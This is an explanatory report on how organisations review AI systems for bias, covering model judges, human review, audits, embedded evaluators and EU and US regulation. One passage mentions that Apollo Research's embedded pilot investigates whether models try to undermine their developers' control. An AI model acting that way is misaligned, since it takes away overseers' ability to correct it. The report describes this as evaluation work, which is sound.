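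A developer who trains a chatbot until an AI judge stops flagging its answers could also remove only the wording that the judge detects and leave the underlying bias. In a similar case, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in response to AI reviews, without doing any new science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

People have shared blind spots too. Physicians and equity experts, for example, missed Med-PaLM 2's false claim about skin thickness. A model judge is still useful if it catches some of what the available human reviewers miss. To find out whether it does, developers need to compare what the model and the reviewers miss on cases with known answers.

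### Models that screen and people who decide

Amin and colleagues recommend combining model estimates with regular checks by people. In the simplest design, a model reads everything and people judge what it flags.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are biased, and the reviewing model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. People then read 5,750 outputs instead of 100,000 and see 800 of the biased ones. The other 200 are among the 94,250 that nobody reads. Some of these misses could be serious. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a study of German medical texts, replacing the expert panel with a model judge left 10% of the major or critical errors undetected.

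Checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs is a sensible precaution, but it finds few of these cases. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two biased outputs. Reviewers would probably find more by focusing on areas where judges are known to be weak, such as stereotypes about income or religion, or prejudice expressed in Hindi.

A random sample is more useful for correcting averages. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combines model ratings with human ratings collected group by group. In simplified form, if a model gives 10,000 comments an average offensiveness of 2.1, and older people rate a random 200 of them 0.4 points higher on average than the model does, then 2.5 is a reasonable estimate of older people's average for the whole set. The developer still has to recruit people from every group being studied, but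 each group needs to rate only a small share of the comments. The correction does not identify which of the other 9,800 comments the model rated wrongly.

People who make the final decision should record their own view before they see the model's. Otherwise its recommendation may change how readily they flag an output, as happened in Benk and Miller's experiment.

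## How organisations build review into development

Reviewers can correct a system only while someone is still able and willing to change it. A company that wants to catch bias early therefore has to review each decision about the system as it is made, and agree in advance who must answer reviewers' objections.

### A hiring program from first idea to daily use

Suppose a company wants to build a program that ranks applicants for jobs in call centres. No law prescribes its whole review process, but the evidence on reviewers suggests something like this:

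| Stage | Who reviews | What they see | What they record | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Call-centre staff, recruiters, recent applicants | The proposed label and some alternatives | Who would lose under each label | The executive who approved the project |
| Data | A statistician and an employment specialist | Where the records came from and how many people each group has | Gaps, and what the company cannot test | The head of data |
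| Labelling guidelines | Trial annotators and recruiters | Draft instructions and 100 applications | Each person's labels and reasons | The author of the guidelines |
| Testing | Statisticians from outside the team, then a mixed panel | Differences between groups | Whether the job justifies each difference | The product manager |
| Release | A committee with a member from outside the team | Unresolved objections and the replies to them | The decision, its reasons and any dissent | A named senior executive |
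| Monitoring | Statisticians and a complaints officer | Pass rates, new tests and complaints | Each problem and what the company did | The product manager |

The project is easiest to stop or redirect at the first review. Suppose the managers propose to predict how long each new employee will stay. Some people leave call centres because they are bad at the job, but others leave because of unreliable childcare or a long bus journey. Using this label would therefore lower the scores of applicants with those problems, much as using health costs lowered the scores of Black patients. Staff who have worked the phones may well notice this if the company asks them who would lose under each possible label. They may also find faults in the alternatives, since supervisors' ratings can reflect prejudice and the number of calls an employee resolves depends on who gets the night shift.

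At the data stage, reviewers can count the applicants in each group to find groups too small for a reliable test. Suppose only 30 of 5,000 past applicants said they had a disability, and the program would pass 20% of such applicants in the long run. The pass rate among those 30 could easily fall anywhere from 5% to 35%. The statistician should record that the company cannot test the program properly for disabled applicants. The head of data then has to find more data, test the program another way or tell customers about the gap in testing.

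Each annotator tries out the draft guidelines alone and writes a sentence explaining each low mark. If some annotators mark applicants down for a two-year gap in employment and others ignore it, the guidelines may be unclear, or the annotators may disagree about whether gaps matter. Clearer wording solves only the first problem. For the second, the company has to decide whether gaps matter, and it should hear from people who have taken time off to raise children or recover from an illness.

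Testing can follow the order used by the exam board for American emergency physicians, with statistics first and a panel second. The statisticians might find, for example, that the program gives lower scores to applicants who have worked in care homes, most of whom are women. The panel then judges whether the job justifies the lower scores. Unlike the board, the company can also include some features that showed no difference between groups, without telling the panel which, to check how often the panel objects to them. Panellists write down a verdict and a reason before they talk to each other, so that nobody drops an objection just because the rest disagree. If anyone objects, the product manager has to reply in writing.

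A manager can reply to reviewers in writing and still release the product unchanged, so at least one reviewer needs the power to delay the release. Managers can reasonably object that one stubborn person could then block every product. A compromise is to limit the delay to, say, ten working days, after which a named executive can overrule the reviewer by signing a statement of reasons. Reviewers who lose the argument can attach a minority report, so that a problem only one of them noticed stays on the record.

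After the release, the company compares how often applicants from each group pass. If 20% of men and 16% of women pass, and 100 applicants of each sex apply every month, the gap takes more than seven months to reach twice its standard error, and even then the company has only about a 50% chance of noticing it. A correspondence experiment can give an answer much sooner, so the statisticians should repeat one regularly and whenever the developers update the program.

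### Finding, paying and protecting reviewers

Companies have found it hard to recruit outside reviewers. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had all tried to involve users in testing AI products. Most had first tested the products within their own teams. One team invented personas to represent the artists on its platform, but a member concluded that a group of white people could not understand Black artists through "fictional cards". GenderMag's personas worked better, but they describe ways of using technology rather than experiences of race.

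Talking to real people sometimes changed the whole project. One company was using a database "full of rich white people" to predict who would donate to a client institution. After speaking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team reconsidered how it had defined the problem.

All 12 practitioners had trouble recruiting the people they wanted. Six relied heavily on personal networks or existing customers. An American company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users who could judge whether its labels for the sea between their countries were offensive. Another team tried to work out which combinations of identities it needed, but got lost when the combinations "blew up into a billion different categories".

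The call-centre company could keep its list short by starting from the features its program uses. If the program scores gaps in employment, the company needs reviewers who have had such gaps. If it scores written English, the company needs people who learned English as adults. Local organisations can help find these reviewers, as a violence-prevention group did for the researchers in Chicago.

A relevant background does not make someone a good reviewer, so the company could also give candidates a test with known answers, including as many unbiased cases as biased ones. Such a test is better for assessing statistical skill and knowledge of the job than for assessing lived experience. When the right answer depends on values, rejecting candidates who disagree with the answer key would exclude the views the company was looking for.

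All 12 practitioners paid their users, but several didn't know how to pay for open-ended work. One asked whether to pay people for their time, for chatting or for proposing hypotheses. Another's team considered paying more for good feedback, but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good". An hourly rate doesn't require that definition, and it doesn't reward people for flagging more.

Hourly pay also lets reviewers take breaks without losing money, which matters if they have to read abuse of people like themselves. A company can warn reviewers about what they will see, let them refuse a topic, rotate the worst material and pay for counselling. Reviewers of a hiring program should need little of this support, because scores and job histories are rarely as upsetting as the insults the Korean graduates had to provoke.

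Instructions can also shape what reviewers find. Eight practitioners wanted better ways to guide users, some of whom had misunderstood the task or left out important details. But six worried that too much guidance would make users think like the developers. Asking whether an output is biased against women, for example, may stop users from looking for anything else. One team got more critical comments after explaining the reasons for its design, and its users began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all.

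### Why companies do not always act on users' reports

Users' reports did not fit the way companies normally make decisions. In ordinary annotation work, a company may discard an annotator who keeps contradicting the others. One practitioner pointed out that in an audit, "auditor number 39" may be the only person who found the real problem. Managers also wanted numbers, and when another practitioner could offer only "a complex story" about what users thought of a recommendation, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

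Concerns about reputation and profit were also obstacles. Six practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and one described users who looked for the worst output they could find and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Eight said companies would fix some users' complaints before others'. One of them said a business team would put a large group of researchers from a major institute ahead of one user at a community college, because priority depends on "yelling power". Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target audience.

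Five practitioners also collected quotations from users to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. Three of the 12 did all this work on their own initiative, outside their official role. People like this are probably more committed than most, so the average company may well do less to involve users.

Later research also found limited participation. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed research projects and interviewed practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). Most projects consulted people on narrow questions, and few let them help decide what to build. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed industry staff for *Going Public* (2023) and found that commercial AI labs made little use of public participation, partly because of its cost and the pressure to release products.

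### Internal audit

An internal audit makes review a duty, so it no longer depends on a few committed employees. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted auditing methods from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit has five steps:

- scoping, in which auditors examine the product's purpose and whom it could harm
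- mapping, in which they identify the people who are building it and those it affects
- collecting documents, such as descriptions of the training data and intended uses
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- reflection, in which they compare the risks with the company's principles and plan how to reduce them

One borrowed technique, failure modes and effects analysis, requires a team to list the ways a system could fail. For the call-centre program, the list might include screen-reading software leaving part of an applicant's form blank. The auditors would estimate how likely and how serious this failure is, and the developers would have to explain how they would prevent or detect it.

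Internal auditors can see data, documents and unreleased versions that outsiders usually cannot, and they can act before a product harms anyone. But they work for the same employer as the people they audit, and they may be unable to publish what they find. Raji and colleagues acknowledge these limits and see internal audit as a complement to outside scrutiny. They demonstrate their method on a fictional product, so the paper does not show that audited systems are less biased.

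### The criticism that participation is token

A company can consult people without changing anything, which Mona Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that people already take part in machine learning as workers, for example by labelling images, often without recognition or fair pay. Consultation asks for people's opinions during a particular project, while participation as justice gives affected people lasting influence. Sloane and colleagues worry that companies will present labelling work or a short consultation as if it gave people such influence.

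In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue that participation can lend legitimacy to a product that the participants would rather not have, and that it cannot replace regulation or democratic decisions. One of their better examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that gathered recordings from its community to build speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the data.

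Companies can argue that even a brief consultation sometimes reveals bias. If a former carer spends an afternoon testing a call-centre program and notices that it marks down carers, the company can fix the problem whatever its motives for inviting the carer. Lasting influence also takes time that many people do not have, and somebody still has to choose who represents a group.

These replies justify limited participation as long as the company doesn't exaggerate it. One way to check for exaggeration is to count how often reviewers' objections changed the product. The emergency physicians' board has published such figures for its panels, and an AI company could do the same.

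### Automated risk reviews

Some companies are trying to use fewer human reviewers. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision, which lists the risks an AI system has identified and the conditions for launch. The team then confirms that it has met those conditions. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automation had taken over much of the work.

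Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on people for new and complex issues. Many product updates are trivial, and specialists who don't have to review those can spend more time on the rest. But in the documents NPR saw, Meta also discussed automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees objected that product teams are not experts in these risks and that Meta judges the teams largely on how quickly they launch products.

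A questionnaire is particularly weak at catching bias that the team filling it in has not noticed. A team that doesn't know its feature treats two groups differently will not mention this on the form, so the AI system cannot take it into account. A company could measure the problem by sending a random sample of automatically approved products to human reviewers and counting how often they disagree with the approval.

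### Outside assessors with inside access

In late 2026 two leading AI companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

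METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but it decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

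In an early case, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had announced. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

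In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.

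Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

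Critics say that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, who she argues "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

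Another concern is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

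The assessors mainly examine safety, not bias against social groups. OpenAI's four assessors look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's work at Anthropic concerns the risks of advanced models. But bias auditors could work under similar terms. With the same access, they could examine training data and internal test results, which the researchers who audited hiring models from outside never saw. The right to describe redactions would also let them report that a company had withheld its error rates for a group, even if they could not publish the rates.

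### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies hiring programs and many medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people customers will use the system on. Developers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

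The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

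Diverse development teams, by contrast, are voluntary under the Act. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct that can cover team diversity and the participation of affected people. The call-centre company's customers will therefore need qualified overseers, but the company could legally build the program with a team of people from similar backgrounds.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. A delay received the European Parliament's approval in June 2026, followed by final approval from member states' governments that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Mills reports that the deadline for systems such as hiring programs was extended by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, while the duties on data and human oversight stayed the same (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).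 The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2028.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes to the Act are meant to help companies comply while keeping its main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone its requirements. People who want stronger protection object instead that job applicants must wait longer for it.

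The duties also have gaps. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that only developers must make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on how the customer organises the work. Awareness may not be enough, since professionals warned by the Joint Research Centre still followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. The Act also does not specify which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, so companies have to decide much of this themselves.

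### American standards and New York City's audits

The US has no comparable federal law, but NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It recommends that a team diverse in demographics, disciplines, experience and expertise inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. It also recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

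In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The administration presented this as a way to keep ideology out of technical standards. An opponent could answer that teams need varied members for a technical reason, because they find faults that similar people would miss.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum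 ratio.

Publishing the ratios lets applicants and researchers see differences that no single applicant could detect, but the ratios do not compare equally qualified people. The law also covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law and how many did not use a covered tool.

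Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### What the US government means by "unbiased"

In federal purchasing, "unbiased" mainly refers to a model's political and factual content. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House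 budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

The order's supporters point to image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures to make their pictures more diverse. They argue that government staff need accurate tools and that taxpayers should not pay for a company's politics. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fear that the order will discourage companies from correcting real discrimination in their models. The order also gives officials influence over what counts as neutral, which the companies' own tests of political slant have not settled.

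This definition only partly overlaps with the one used in hiring audits. The order opposes discrimination by race or sex, so a model that added points for women would probably violate it. But a language model could answer every political question evenly and still give lower scores to applicants with Black-sounding names. A correspondence experiment could reveal this, but tests of political neutrality would not.

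In April 2025, the administration also ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a rule that treats everyone alike disadvantages one group without a good reason. Supporters of the order say such cases push employers to balance their numbers by race instead of judging individuals. Critics reply that an algorithm can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and that comparing outcomes is often the only way to find out. The order did not repeal the laws, so applicants can still sue for discrimination, as some have sued Workday.
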